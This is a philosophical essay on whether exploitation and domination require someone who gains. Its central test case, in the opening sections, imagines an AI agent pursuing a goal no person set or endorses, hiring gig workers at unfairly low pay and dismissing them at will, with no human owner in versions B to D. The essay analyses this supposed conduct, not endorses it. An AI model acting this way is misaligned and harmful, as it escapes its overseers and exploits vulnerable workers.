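# Exploitation and Domination Without a Beneficiary

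## The question and the terms it uses

Exploitation and domination are two of the main wrongs that political philosophers find in how people treat one another. To exploit someone, on the usual understanding, is to gain from them unfairly, and to dominate someone is to hold uncontrolled power over them. Both seem to require a culprit who profits or rules, but plenty of hardship has no obvious culprit. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for unjust positions that many people produce through ordinary, mostly lawful actions, with no single wrongdoer. Theorists of structural injustice have broadened both concepts to cover such hardship. Philosophers disagree about how far the concepts can be broadened, and whether there can be exploitation when nobody gains or domination when nobody rules. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with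 little supervision, sharpen the disagreement because they can now recruit and manage people, and could in principle do so for no human's benefit.

### An employer that serves no one

Suppose an AI agent controls some money. It posts small jobs online (photograph a shopfront, collect a parcel, hold a sign on a corner) and hires whoever answers. It pays them unfairly little and dismisses them at will, without giving reasons or allowing appeals. People take the work because they have no better option. The agent is pursuing a goal that no person set or endorses. The goal may have arisen from an accident of training, or from instructions that were garbled as programs passed them along.

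The test case uses figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). An hour's work is worth ten dollars to the hirer. The worker needs two dollars to subsist and is paid three. The deal therefore creates a surplus of eight dollars an hour, of which the worker keeps one. The test case has four versions, which differ in where the other seven dollars go.

In version A, a human owner collects the seven dollars, though the owner did not choose the goal and may know nothing about the hiring. In version B, the agent keeps the money and spends it on its goal. Version C is the same as version B, except that the agent has a welfare of its own, so that its existence can go better or worse for it, and the money makes it go better. In version D, there is no single agent. Many separate systems post jobs, set prices and rank workers, and their joint effect drains the people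 who depend on them, while the seven dollars are lost to fees and duplicated orders without enriching anybody.

Parts of this already exist. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people whom AI agents can hire for errands. In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna manages a shop, Andon Market, for the startup Andon Labs. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports Luna's first dismissal of a worker. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had to be told to look up the attendance policy it had written. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* likewise reports that Luna acted only after its human operators prompted a review.

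That shop is close to version A without the underpayment. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The company said this means nobody's livelihood "depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added that this was only "for now".

Version B is more speculative, though lawyers and AI researchers have begun to plan for it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, bills subscribers and fulfils its contracts without human managers. It would keep running even if the record of who owns it were lost. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that raises its own funds, pays its own server costs and outlives its owner, and they expect ownerless systems to become common.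 Where nobody can trace an owner, Fagan proposes that the first party to gain control of the system should own it, with a bounty if the system's value is too small an incentive. That would turn version B back into version A. A person would then receive the seven dollars, but the change of ownership would not itself raise the wage above three.

The four versions are a thought experiment meant to sort theories, so it matters little how likely each one is. Version C can assume that the agent has a welfare without settling whether any actual AI system does, since a theory of exploitation should give an answer either way.

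### What the two charges mean

"Exploit" can be morally neutral, as when a chess player exploits a weak defence. In the moral sense, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The standard example is a hiker, lost in the desert, who meets a seller asking $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker buys it and survives, so exploitation need not leave its victim worse off than no deal would, but it does leave them worse off than a fair deal would. The same is true of the worker paid three dollars an hour.

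Philosophers disagree about what makes a deal unfair. One possible answer is a lopsided split of the surplus, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation says this cannot explain some cases, including the desert sale. In the test case, the pay is by stipulation unfair on whatever standard is right, which isolates the question of whether exploitation requires a beneficiary.

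Whether anyone gains does seem to affect whether we call a wrong exploitation. The same entry contrasts two complaints about medical training. One is that senior staff insult and belittle students, which is abuse, but nobody profits from it in any normal sense. The other is that interns work long hours for low pay, which is called exploitation because hospitals or patients plausibly do profit. Refusing to hire someone because of their race also wrongs them, but it would be odd to call this exploitation when the employer gains nothing. Most philosophers, though not all, accept the benefit condition, under which A exploits B only if A gains something from B.

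According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists generally agree that domination involves an unconstrained and unjust power to define other people or control the conditions in which they act. The standard example is slavery. Suppose a master is entitled to whip his slaves but by temperament leaves them alone. They are still unfree, because he could interfere at will. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to read the master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer, which most people find absurd.

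Neo-republicanism, the school of Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, starts from this thought and defines freedom as the absence of domination. Its name refers to the tradition of Machiavelli, Harrington and other writers on self-governing republics, not to any political party. For neo-republicans, domination is exposure to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, making a similar point: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

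### Four roles

In the desert sale, the seller both sets the price and keeps the money, so the example doesn't separate the person who acts from the person who gains. These roles are easier to distinguish in the case of hospital interns, where the intern is harmed, an administrator acts by drawing up the rota, and the hospital or its patients gain. A further arrangement makes the harm possible, such as licensing rules under which nobody can become a doctor without serving as an intern first. The administrator may draw a fixed salary and gain nothing from the long shifts, while patients may gain a good deal without ever having met an administrator.

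Rules and institutions can make one group vulnerable and advance the interests of another without themselves benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation warns against treating the arrangement itself as a beneficiary, as people do when they speak of the system profiting from the poor.

On the usual definitions, exploitation requires someone who gains, and domination requires someone who acts or could act. Removing the beneficiary therefore threatens the two charges differently. A slaveholder whose plantation loses money every year still has power over his slaves, so their complaint of domination is just as strong, but their complaint of exploitation might need re-examining. Version B removes the human who profits, which immediately puts exploitation in question, while domination remains if software can hold power in the relevant sense. Domination comes into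 similar doubt only in version D, where no single agent remains.

| Version | Who acts | Where the seven dollars go | What becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the AI agent | to a human owner | whether an owner who directed nothing is the exploiter |
| B | the AI agent | into the agent's own account | whether keeping money for a goal counts as gaining |
| C | the AI agent, which has a welfare | into the agent's own account, to its good | whether it matters that the one who gains is not human |
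| D | no single agent | nowhere in particular | whether either charge has anyone to name |

### Agents, principals and structures

The word "agent" has two senses that usually apply to the same thing, but the test case separates them. In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. A purchasing manager, for example, is an agent of the company's owners. Fagan notes that owners give such managers discretion because a manager who could buy raw materials only at a fixed price would miss the chance to buy for less when the market fell. In philosophy, an agent is anything that acts on its own beliefs and aims, whoever they serve. The AI agent in versions B and C is an agent only in the philosophical sense, because it has no principal.

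In the philosopher's sense, an agent has to meet only three conditions, which List (2021) sets out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. It has states that represent how things are, it has states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on those representations to bring the world closer to what it would like. The program in the test case keeps a record of who accepts three dollars an hour, works towards a target, and posts jobs and releases payments accordingly. A sceptic will say that its "beliefs" are a figure of speech. But List argues, in the case of corporations, which also have no brain, that if nobody can make sense of a thing's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. The argument carries over fairly well to an AI system, at least where predicting its behaviour requires knowing its goals.

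List distinguishes this minimal agency from two richer capacities, moral reasoning and conscious experience. Version B requires neither. Version C adds a welfare, which on many views requires consciousness, and in 2021 List thought conscious AI was still a very hypothetical prospect.

The same account distinguishes version D from versions B and C. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and List denies that workers on strike do, even though they coordinate. A corporation is an agent because its organisation lets it behave as one thing with aims. A large fleet of programs might also be a single agent if it is well enough organised, and the case would then fall under B or C. Version D stipulates that treating the systems as one agent would explain nothing about what they do.

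Leibo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human principal that an AI system might have, owners and guardians. An owner holds rights over the system, generally including the right to sell or destroy it. A guardian manages the system's affairs and owes it a duty of care, much as a board of directors owes duties to a corporation. Only an owner is a natural beneficiary. Appointing a guardian in version B would give the workers someone to hold accountable without giving anyone a share of the seven dollars, so requiring a human in charge is different from requiring a human who gains. Leibo and colleagues add that both relationships fail when the owner has died or the guardian cannot be found.

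"Structure" is the loosest of these terms. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) uses it for the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people find already in place when they act, and for the social positions these create, which offer different ranges of opportunities. In the test case, the structure includes the marketplace's terms of payment, the absence of other work nearby, and the labour law protections that people who take jobs by the hour have or lack. Young warns against picturing structures as objects independent of people, since they exist only in what people do, and adds that they often produce results nobody intended. The philosopher Sally Haslanger similarly treats relations between individuals as part of a structure, and structures as the context in which people act. Neither description makes a structure an agent in List's sense,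 which is why the claim that a structure dominates people is contested, unlike the claim that it leaves them few options.

### What hangs on the label

The choice of word makes a practical difference, even to a person earning three dollars an hour. Leibo and colleagues would ask whether it makes such a difference, a method they borrow from the pragmatist philosopher William James.

Suppose the agent raises the wage to nine dollars but still dismisses people at will. The raise largely answers the workers' complaint of exploitation, that the agent took more than its share, but hardly affects their complaint of domination, that the agent can do as it likes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism describes the neo-republican remedy as making the master less of a master, whereas the older tradition of advice to princes tried to make him a better person. For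 these workers, that would mean notice, a hearing, somebody with the authority to overrule the agent, or another source of income so that losing the job mattered less, though they could have all of these and still earn a wage of three dollars.

Whether the wrong is called exploitation or domination also determines whom the worker can address. If it is exploitation, the obvious target is whoever has the seven dollars, and the obvious repair is to hand some of them back. That works in version A. In version B a court might seize the money in the account, but it is unclear whether the workers would be recovering an exploiter's gain or merely collecting wages that somebody should have paid. If the wrong is domination, the target is whoever holds the power, and emptying the account would not remedy it while the agent remained free to hire and fire. Version D has no account to seize and no power-holder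 to restrain, so the worker is left with the terms of the marketplace and the many people who keep it running, none of whom did anything unusual.

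## Who gains in Iris Young's theory of structural injustice

Young explained structural injustice with the story of Sandy, an invented single mother of two. In the version from Young's 2003 lecture, Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to leave her run-down apartment in the city because a developer has bought the building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She doesn't much mind, because the rent is too high and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work. But most of the housing near the mall is family homes, and the few apartments there are very expensive. Everywhere she can afford is a long bus ride from work, so she uses her savings for the down payment on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, where she will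 sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there usually do. She has spent her savings on the car, so she can't pay the deposit and faces homelessness.

Everyone she deals with acts lawfully, and some are kind. A man at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to arrange viewings for her. Himmelreich and Lim suggest in *AI and Structural Injustice* that her old landlord sold because he could not afford to maintain the building properly.

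Young thought that Sandy suffers an injustice all the same. Sandy is not to blame, since she holds a steady job and plays by the rules. Nor is she simply unlucky, because a shortage of decent, affordable homes is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and no large non-profit housing sector. Renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers and planners together produced the shortage by going about their normal business, so no particular person did this to her. Young did not blame the landlord for selling, because current norms do not require landlords to rehouse their tenants, and requiring it would already mean changing the structure. She did not deny that individuals commit wrongs in housing markets and deserve blame for them, as when a landlord discriminates, but blaming them does not explain why there are too few affordable homes for everyone in Sandy's position.

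Young admitted in a footnote that she lacked the space to defend her distinction between social causes and bad luck, and she assumed, without much argument, that Sandy's situation is unjust. A sceptic could accept every detail of the story and still call it a misfortune with social causes. One reply is that other people benefit from the same arrangements. The developer hopes for a profit, the condominium buyers get renovated homes near the centre, and landlords can charge more when homes are scarce. Whether such people matter to the injustice depends on how one reads Young's definition.

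### The last clause of the definition

In her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young says that structural injustice exists when social processes "put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of what they need to develop and use their abilities. She adds that the same processes "enable others to dominate" or to have plenty of opportunities to develop and use their own abilities. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff discusses this definition in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024).

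In Young's definition, "social processes" excludes the crimes of individuals and, as Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) makes explicit, the deliberately repressive policies of a state. "Large groups" means Sandy's case counts because many people share her position. "Systematic threat" means the harm need not have happened yet. Sandy is not homeless when the story ends, but she is at serious risk of homelessness, and Wolff welcomes a definition that counts this as enough. "Domination or deprivation" covers both living under someone else's power and lacking the means to make something of one's life.

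Young's 2005 article has a clause about the people whom the processes enable, who get "access to an abundance of resources". The similar clause in her book refers to opportunities instead, so the advantaged have more of exactly what the threatened lack. Neither version requires the advantaged to have taken anything from anyone. A well-paid tenant with five apartments to choose from fits the clause even if she has never received any of Sandy's money. The clause is therefore weaker than the benefit condition on exploitation.

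A case from Himmelreich and Lim's chapter shows how people can be favoured without anyone intending it. Hospitals used an algorithm to select patients for special treatment programmes that treated past medical spending as a measure of need. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. If places in a programme were limited, some white patients will have received places that would otherwise have gone to Black patients. Those white patients gained from a process that none of them controlled and that they probably didn't know about.

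The wording of the definition suggests that an advantaged group is part of the concept. In both the article and the book, Young joined the two halves with "at the same time", as though one process had both effects. This reading also fits her account of what makes a structure unjust. She pointed out that all social structures constrain people, so the injustice has to lie in how they constrain and enable people, and in how this affects their opportunities. On this reading, a town where everyone is equally badly housed has a serious problem but not a structural injustice. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), retells Sandy's story along these lines. It holds that nobody should be so insecure, "particularly in an affluent society in which others benefit" from the practices responsible. The word "particularly" allows for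 the possibility that Sandy's insecurity would be unjust anyway and that other people's benefit makes it worse.

Young's 2003 lecture supports a looser reading, on which structural injustice usually involves advantaged people but does not require them. She described structural injustices there as harms that come to people through structural processes in which many take part. She added that such injustices "usually" produce privileged people as well as victims, so the presence of privileged people is not part of the definition.

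Wolff finds it unclear whether Young meant to give a strict definition of structural injustice or a sufficient condition, meaning one way among others for a structure to be unjust. He prefers the second reading. He grants that domination may well need a dominator, but sees less reason to think that one person's deprivation needs another's advantage. Suppose families move to an area for its bus service, and the operator then cuts the service at such short notice that they can no longer get to work or school. Or suppose a small change to the tax code, made for good reasons, puts small companies out of business. Wolff thinks one could call either an injustice without finding anybody who gained. He adds that the strict reading makes injustice zero-sum. It also removes the puzzle that Young started from, because anyone who benefited from Sandy's deprivation would have an obvious duty to compensate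 her.

These last two objections are strong against a definition that requires somebody to profit from the victim's loss, but weaker against what Young wrote. The tenant with five apartments to choose from has nothing of Sandy's to give back, and her advantage need not match Sandy's loss. The bus case is also less clear than it looks, because neighbours with cars still get to work. The families who relied on the bus are therefore worse placed than other people, even if nobody profits from the cut.

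A better test would remove the better-placed people as well as the profits. Wolff comes close to this when he imagines people polluting the air by burning fallen wood collected from a forest. Nobody sells the fuel, and presumably everyone breathes the smoke. But he offers this as a structural harm that is *not* an injustice, though he insists that society has strong reason to remedy it. So his examples show that injustice can exist without anyone profiting, but not that it can exist when nobody is better placed than anybody else.

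The definition's exact wording cannot settle who gains. Young left *Responsibility for Justice* unfinished, and it appeared after her death, according to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Her earlier work is more explicit about those who benefit.

### Exploitation and domination in 1990

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young treated oppression and domination as the two main forms of injustice. Her chapter on oppression, since published separately as *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young 2014), begins with how the word's meaning changed. Oppression used to mean tyranny by a ruling group, but the left-wing movements of the 1960s and 1970s extended it to the disadvantages that well-meaning people impose on others through habits, stereotypes and ordinary rules. In this wider sense, Young wrote, an oppressed group "need not have a correlate oppressing group". But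 she added that some group is always privileged in relation to the oppressed one.

Young divided oppression into five forms, any one of which is enough to make a group oppressed.

| Form of oppression | What the group suffers | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | other people receive the results of its labour | those who benefit from the labour |
| Marginalisation | the labour system has no use for it | people with a recognised place in work and social life |
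| Powerlessness | it takes orders and rarely gives any | professionals, who have more authority and independence |
| Cultural imperialism | a dominant group's outlook passes for the normal one | the dominant group |
| Violence | its members face attack because they belong to it | the attackers, and people who have no such fear |

Young defines exploitation as a steady process that transfers the results of one social group's labour to the benefit of another. She took the idea from Marx but applied it well beyond wages. In much of the world's agriculture, she noted, men sell the goods women produce and often keep all the income. Women also give men emotional care that men do not return, which frees men for other work. Hotel porters and chambermaids, who in the United States are often Black or Latino, raise the status of the guests they serve. Because status, comfort and free time count as benefits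 here, a beneficiary is easier to find than if only money counted.

Young did not always say exactly who benefits. Writers on race and labour disagree about whether low pay for Black and Latino workers benefits white people in general or only the owners of capital, and she declined to take a side. Her definition requires a group that gains, but one can apply it before settling who belongs to that group. The wrong also lies in the continuing process. Paying back the money would not end it, because the same transfers would recreate the inequality unless the institutions changed.

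Marginalisation comes closest to a harm from which nobody gains. Marginalised people are those whom the system of labour "cannot or will not use", among them many old people, disabled people and young people who cannot find a first job. Since nobody employs them, nobody receives the results of their labour. Young thought marginalisation may be the most dangerous form of oppression. She argued that even people who live comfortably can suffer from it, because it leaves them bored, feeling useless and lacking self-respect. An employer who turns marginalised people away may gain nothing by it, but Young still described their condition by contrast with that of people who have a recognised part in social cooperation, and she called their poverty unjust "especially in a society where others have plenty".

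Young treated domination as a separate concept. In her 1990 account, people live under domination when other people or groups can set the conditions of their action and they cannot do the same in return. Those others may set the conditions directly or through the wider consequences of their actions. One of her examples, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, is a judge's power over a defendant. The judge has this power only because prison wardens, record keepers, parole officers and lawyers will act on the judgment.

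Young's definition of domination also includes a second group, whose role is to decide. A judge, for example, need not benefit from sentencing anyone. Wartenberg thought that relationships of domination last because the dominators keep benefiting from them, but this explains why domination persists and is not part of Young's definition. Her definitions therefore keep the usual difference between exploitation and domination, but they allow whole groups to gain or control, including groups whose members are unaware of it.

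### Which structural injustices need someone who gains

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young let powerful people off too lightly. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she points out that Sandy's landlord has power over Sandy before either of them does anything, because he owns the building and the state will enforce his rights. McKeown therefore sorts structural injustices by what powerful agents could do about them. An injustice is *pure* when it is unintended and unforeseeable and no agent can remedy it. It is *avoidable* when people can foresee it and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit from it.

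On McKeown's reading, Young describes the housing shortage as a pure injustice. McKeown reclassifies it as avoidable, drawing on the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee. Desmond reports that about 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants do not. He also describes a South Bronx legal aid programme that prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Governments could pay for more such programmes, and landlords could charge less. McKeown says landlords benefit from high rents, which help to cause homelessness by pricing poor people out, but not from homelessness itself.

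Her example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour. She argues that garment multinationals keep wages down by lobbying, writing their own industry standards and adopting lax codes of conduct. Young had used the same industry in 2005 to show that the people who act can be far removed from the people who gain. Workers' wages are often less than 6 per cent of an item's retail price, yet the small subcontractors who employ them are frequently close to insolvency. The big brands make large profits but rarely own the factories. A worker who looked only at her own employer might therefore conclude that hardly anyone was gaining from her labour.

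McKeown doubts that any pure cases of structural injustice exist. Her best candidate is climate change, because nobody has the capacity to fix it. Stopping it may require replacing an economic system that depends on perpetual growth, which no existing agent can do alone. The case still has gainers, since she allows that companies and states may have prolonged the use of fossil fuels for their own gain.

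Only deliberate injustice requires, by definition, that someone gains. Avoidable injustice requires someone who could help but doesn't. For example, a government might fail to fund legal aid through neglect, without profiting from evictions. Pure injustice requires neither a gainer nor someone who fails to help. However, McKeown also says that social structures are unjust when they result in the oppression or domination of certain groups, and this condition applies to all three types. If she uses "oppression" in Young's sense, then there is a privileged group even in cases of pure injustice.

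McKeown's account of deliberate injustice also requires both intending the harm and benefiting from it, but an agent can do one without the other. A government might keep a minority poor out of ideology, even if doing so greatly harms the government itself. The AI agent in version B of the test case might likewise keep its workers dependent because its goal requires cheap labour, although it has no welfare that could improve. If neither benefits, their conduct is not deliberate injustice in her sense. It would have to count as avoidable, an odd description of actively keeping people poor or dependent.

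Young's definitions only partly fit versions B and D. In version D the seven dollars an hour enrich nobody, so no group benefits from the workers' labour, and the arrangement is not exploitation as she defined it. It could still be a structural injustice. Many people have better options than holding a sign on a corner for three dollars an hour, and if the processes that give them those options also leave the workers with none, the case fits her definition of structural injustice, including its last clause. In version B an agent keeps the money, but it is not a social group in Young's sense, which is a set of people with a shared identity, history or way of life. The agent also sets the workers' conditions, while they cannot set its conditions. This is very close to her idea of domination, except that she had persons and groups of people in mind.

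The hardest case for Young's theory would be a version D that drained everybody alike, leaving no human being better placed than any other. Young held that injustice doesn't require a culprit, but nearly everything she wrote on the subject includes an advantaged group. Calling this case a structural injustice would mean extending her theory, probably by adopting Wolff's proposal that what matters is severe vulnerability, whether or not anyone gains from it.

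## Whether an exploiter must gain

Young's definition of exploitation requires a group that gains from another group's labour. Philosophers who study single transactions usually set a narrower condition, that the exploiter must gain from the victim. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) is the standard modern treatment, stated this benefit condition with Matt Zwolinski in the 2013 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation. They wrote that A cannot take unfair advantage of B "unless A gets some advantage from B".

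They also collected sixteen definitions by other writers. None of these writers denies that the exploiter gains, but their wording varies. Joel Feinberg's exploiter "makes a profit or gain" by turning some characteristic of the victim to his own advantage. For Judith Tormey, exploitation necessarily brings gains "of some kind to someone". The gain could then go to a bystander, although Tormey goes on to speak of what the exploiter gains and the victim loses. Allen Buchanan's exploiter uses people harmfully, as mere instruments, for his own advantage "or for the sake of one's own ends". People can pursue ends that do them no good, so Buchanan's definition may cover exploiters who gain nothing.

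### The argument from neighbouring wrongs

The usual argument that an exploiter must gain is that we have other words for wrongs from which nobody gains, such as "discrimination" for a racist refusal to hire and "abuse" for insulting medical students. The unemployed are a harder example. Wertheimer and Zwolinski allow that unemployment may be a form of oppression, but say that nobody exploits the unemployed unless somebody gains from their lack of work. A Marxist will answer that employers do gain, because a "reserve army" of jobless people competing for the same work lets them pay their staff less. Wertheimer and Zwolinski reply that in this case the employers exploit their staff, and that unemployment only makes this possible. Their reply narrows the condition, because the exploiter must now gain through something the exploited person provides, and benefiting from that person's misfortune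 is not enough.

A gain can also affect whether a wrong counts as exploitation. Many American women once became schoolteachers because professions such as law and medicine would not admit them, which gave society a pool of highly qualified teachers. Wertheimer and Zwolinski suggest that this discrimination may have been exploitative too, even if nobody intended it.

These contrasts support the condition less than they seem to, because they remove the use of people as well as the gain. The employer who turns an applicant away gets no work from him, and the doctor who insults students is not trying to get anything out of them. The examples therefore fit equally well with the idea that exploiting people means using them, whether or not the exploiter gains. A fair test needs a case in which someone uses another person but gains nothing.

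In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other and when one side had a monopoly, and combining the two raised them by more than the sum of the separate effects. Disrespectful attitudes mattered much less. Both unequal gains and power therefore affect what people call exploitation. The researchers report varying how unequal the gains were, but research on how people apply the word has not yet tested whether they still call an unfair deal exploitative when it goes through and the profit is then wiped out.

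### When the product proves worthless

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a better test case. A sweatshop owner works his employees ruthlessly to extract as much profit as he can, but the product unexpectedly loses all its market value. The entry leaves open whether he has exploited them.

In the test case, the employer takes seven dollars of the eight-dollar surplus from each hour's work and the worker keeps one. If fairness means an equal split, each side should get four dollars, so the wage should be six dollars, which is the two the worker needs plus four. At three dollars an hour, she is three dollars short. Other standards give other numbers. Wertheimer's test, as Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, compares the actual shares with those the two sides would have had in a hypothetical competitive market. If such a market would pay seven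 dollars, she is four dollars short.

If the product sells for nothing, the employer loses the three dollars he paid for the hour, while the worker is still one dollar up. Together they have lost two dollars. Splitting that loss equally would leave each of them one dollar down, which means a wage of one dollar. Measured by the outcome, then, the employer overpaid her by two dollars. That cannot be right, because he treated her exactly as he would have if the goods had sold. Her shortfall reappears only if we measure it against the eight-dollar surplus the employer expected when they made the bargain.

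A gamble shows why the expected surplus is generally the better measure. Suppose everyone knows that the product of an hour's work has an even chance of selling for twenty dollars or nothing. The hour is still worth ten dollars on average, and an equal split still gives a wage of six. If the fair wage instead depended on the actual outcome, it would be eleven dollars when the goods sell and one dollar when they don't. The same three-dollar wage would then be eight dollars too low or two dollars too high, depending on whether the goods sell after the worker has gone home. No employer could follow such a rule when making an offer. He might argue that he deserves more than half because he carries the risk. This could reduce the worker's shortfall, but it would still be an argument about how to divide the expected surplus.

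So the terms were unfair when the worker accepted them, but this does not show that they were exploitative. *Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson 2025) describes a common theory on which the exploiter wrongs the victim by taking a larger share of the benefits than he should. The theory has trouble with this case because the owner of worthless stock has no benefits to take. A defender can say that the theory should count expected benefits rather than actual ones, or that the owner only attempted to exploit his workers.

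The political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis gives the best argument for the second answer. In a review of theories of exploitation, he argues that unless exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, we cannot distinguish exploiting people from attempting to exploit them. Suppose a man offers to rescue a drowning child for a million dollars and immediately withdraws the offer. Vrousalis says the man's behaviour was exploitative but may not have resulted in an act of exploitation. On this view, the sweatshop owner also attempted exploitation but did not succeed.

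The comparison is weak because the child gave up nothing, whereas the workers did the work on the owner's terms. The owner got cheap labour even though he failed to sell what it produced, just as a thief has still stolen a painting that turns out to be a forgery. Exploitation is therefore completed, rather than merely attempted, once the unfair bargain goes through, whether or not the exploiter profits.

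Vrousalis also allows the gain to be "short-lived or trivial". On this view, the owner exploited the workers if the goods would have fetched a good price on the day the workers finished them, because he then briefly had something valuable. He did not exploit them if the market had collapsed a day earlier, yet the workers' complaint should be the same in both cases.

### Four versions of the condition

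People who say that an exploiter must gain can mean several things. *Net gain* means that the exploiter ends up better off overall than he would have been without the deal. *Some gain* means that he gets at least one benefit from it, whatever losses follow. *Intended gain* means that he makes the deal in order to benefit, whether or not he does. *Gain to someone*, which is close to Tormey's wording, means that either the exploiter or a third party benefits. The victim's gain can't count, because even the worker on three dollars an hour gains a dollar.

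Two more variations on the sweatshop case help separate these. In one, the employer has always planned to give the seven dollars an hour to a hospital, and buyers pay the hospital directly. In the other, he has always planned to destroy the money, and an assistant burns it as it comes in.

| What happens | Net gain | Some gain | Intended gain | Gain to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goods sell and the employer keeps the money | yes | yes | yes | yes |
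| The goods sell, but a flood then costs him more than he made | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The goods were never saleable | no | no | yes | no |
| The money goes to a hospital, as planned | no | only if achieving an aim counts | only if achieving an aim counts | yes |
| The assistant burns the money, as planned | no | only if achieving an aim counts | only if achieving an aim counts | no |

Requiring a net gain is too strict. If an employer makes seven hundred dollars from a hundred hours of work and then loses nine hundred in a flood, the workers get nothing back. The Stanford entry treats this as clear. Requiring only some gain covers the flood case but not the case of the unsaleable goods, while requiring an intended gain covers both.

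The last two cases are harder. Workers who earn three dollars so that a hospital can have seven seem to have the same complaint as workers whose employer spends the seven on a boat. If the employer burns the money instead, they have no less to complain about, because just as much was taken from them and their work did not even serve a good cause. The wage, the vulnerability and the bargain are the same as in the boat case, although one could say that these workers suffer some wrong other than exploitation. Whether the employer gains in these cases depends on what counts as a benefit.

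### Getting what one wants

In *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, Ehring (2025) argues that wrongful exploitation does not require an objective benefit to the exploiter. On his distinction, a person benefits subjectively from an interaction when it helps satisfy one of their actual, current goals or desires, and objectively when it promotes one of their real interests. Philosophers disagree about what real interests are, including whether they are limited to psychological states.

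A simple case suggests that an exploiter need not benefit objectively, as long as he gets what he wants. A compulsive gambler pays a desperate neighbour three dollars an hour to place bets for him through the night. The bets ruin him, and he doesn't enjoy them. He gets what he wants from the neighbour, but on most accounts it serves none of his real interests. It would be strange to tell her that whether he is exploiting her depends on whether gambling is good for him. Someone who thinks a person's good consists in getting what they want will reject this description, because on that theory the gambler does benefit objectively. But that theory treats getting what one wants and benefiting objectively as the same thing, so requiring an objective benefit adds nothing.

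Ehring's thesis concerns only objective benefit, so someone who accepts it can still require a subjective benefit, or require no benefit at all. The subjective requirement has some initial appeal because the employer who funds the hospital and the one who burns the money both get what they want. Even the owner of the worthless goods gets something he wanted, which was to have them made cheaply.

But nearly everyone who does something deliberately satisfies some desire. The doctor who insults students may want to see them squirm, and the racist employer may want an all-white staff. If these count as benefits, abuse and discrimination also meet the benefit condition, and the main argument for the condition fails. The Stanford entry's wording partly guards against this. In the 2013 edition, the racist employer is not an exploiter because he does not gain from the wrong, while the current edition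 specifies that he does not gain *resources* from it. The added word excludes the satisfactions of prejudice, but it also makes it harder to count as an exploiter an employer who never receives any money because he has it burned.

A better approach is to ask what the exploiter obtains from the victim. The racist employer obtains nothing from the applicant he turns away. The sweatshop owner obtains an hour's labour, whatever happens to the product, and so do the employers who fund the hospital and burn the money. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019), call it a special case of exploitation when someone extracts an exorbitant price just to humiliate the buyer and to show that he can. This differs from insulting a student because the seller humiliates the buyer by taking a payment from him. Obtaining something is not enough for exploitation, since every customer obtains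 something from a shopkeeper. The definition must therefore keep the unfair terms and the use of a vulnerability.

Defenders of the benefit condition can reply that obtaining an hour's labour cheaply *is* a benefit. In that thin sense, their condition holds in every case in the table. But they must then give up the idea that exploitation leaves the exploiter better off, which is what most people would take the condition to mean. The AI agent in version B of the test case could also meet the condition in this thin sense even if it has no welfare of its own.

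### Gains that go to someone else

Writers on exploitation have said little about cases in which one party exploits and another gains. Malmqvist and Szigeti quote Mikhail Valdman's remark that "it is not clear how to handle benefits secured by third parties". Wertheimer did discuss what he called mediated exploitation, in which the person who deals with the victim may only be standing in for someone who asked them to seek a benefit. He also described a Legal Aid lawyer who advises her client to reject a generous settlement because she wants a test case that would help a larger group of people. Malmqvist and Szigeti accept that winning the case could properly count as a benefit to her, since that is her aim. This again relies on a subjective account of benefit, which risks counting too many things as benefits.

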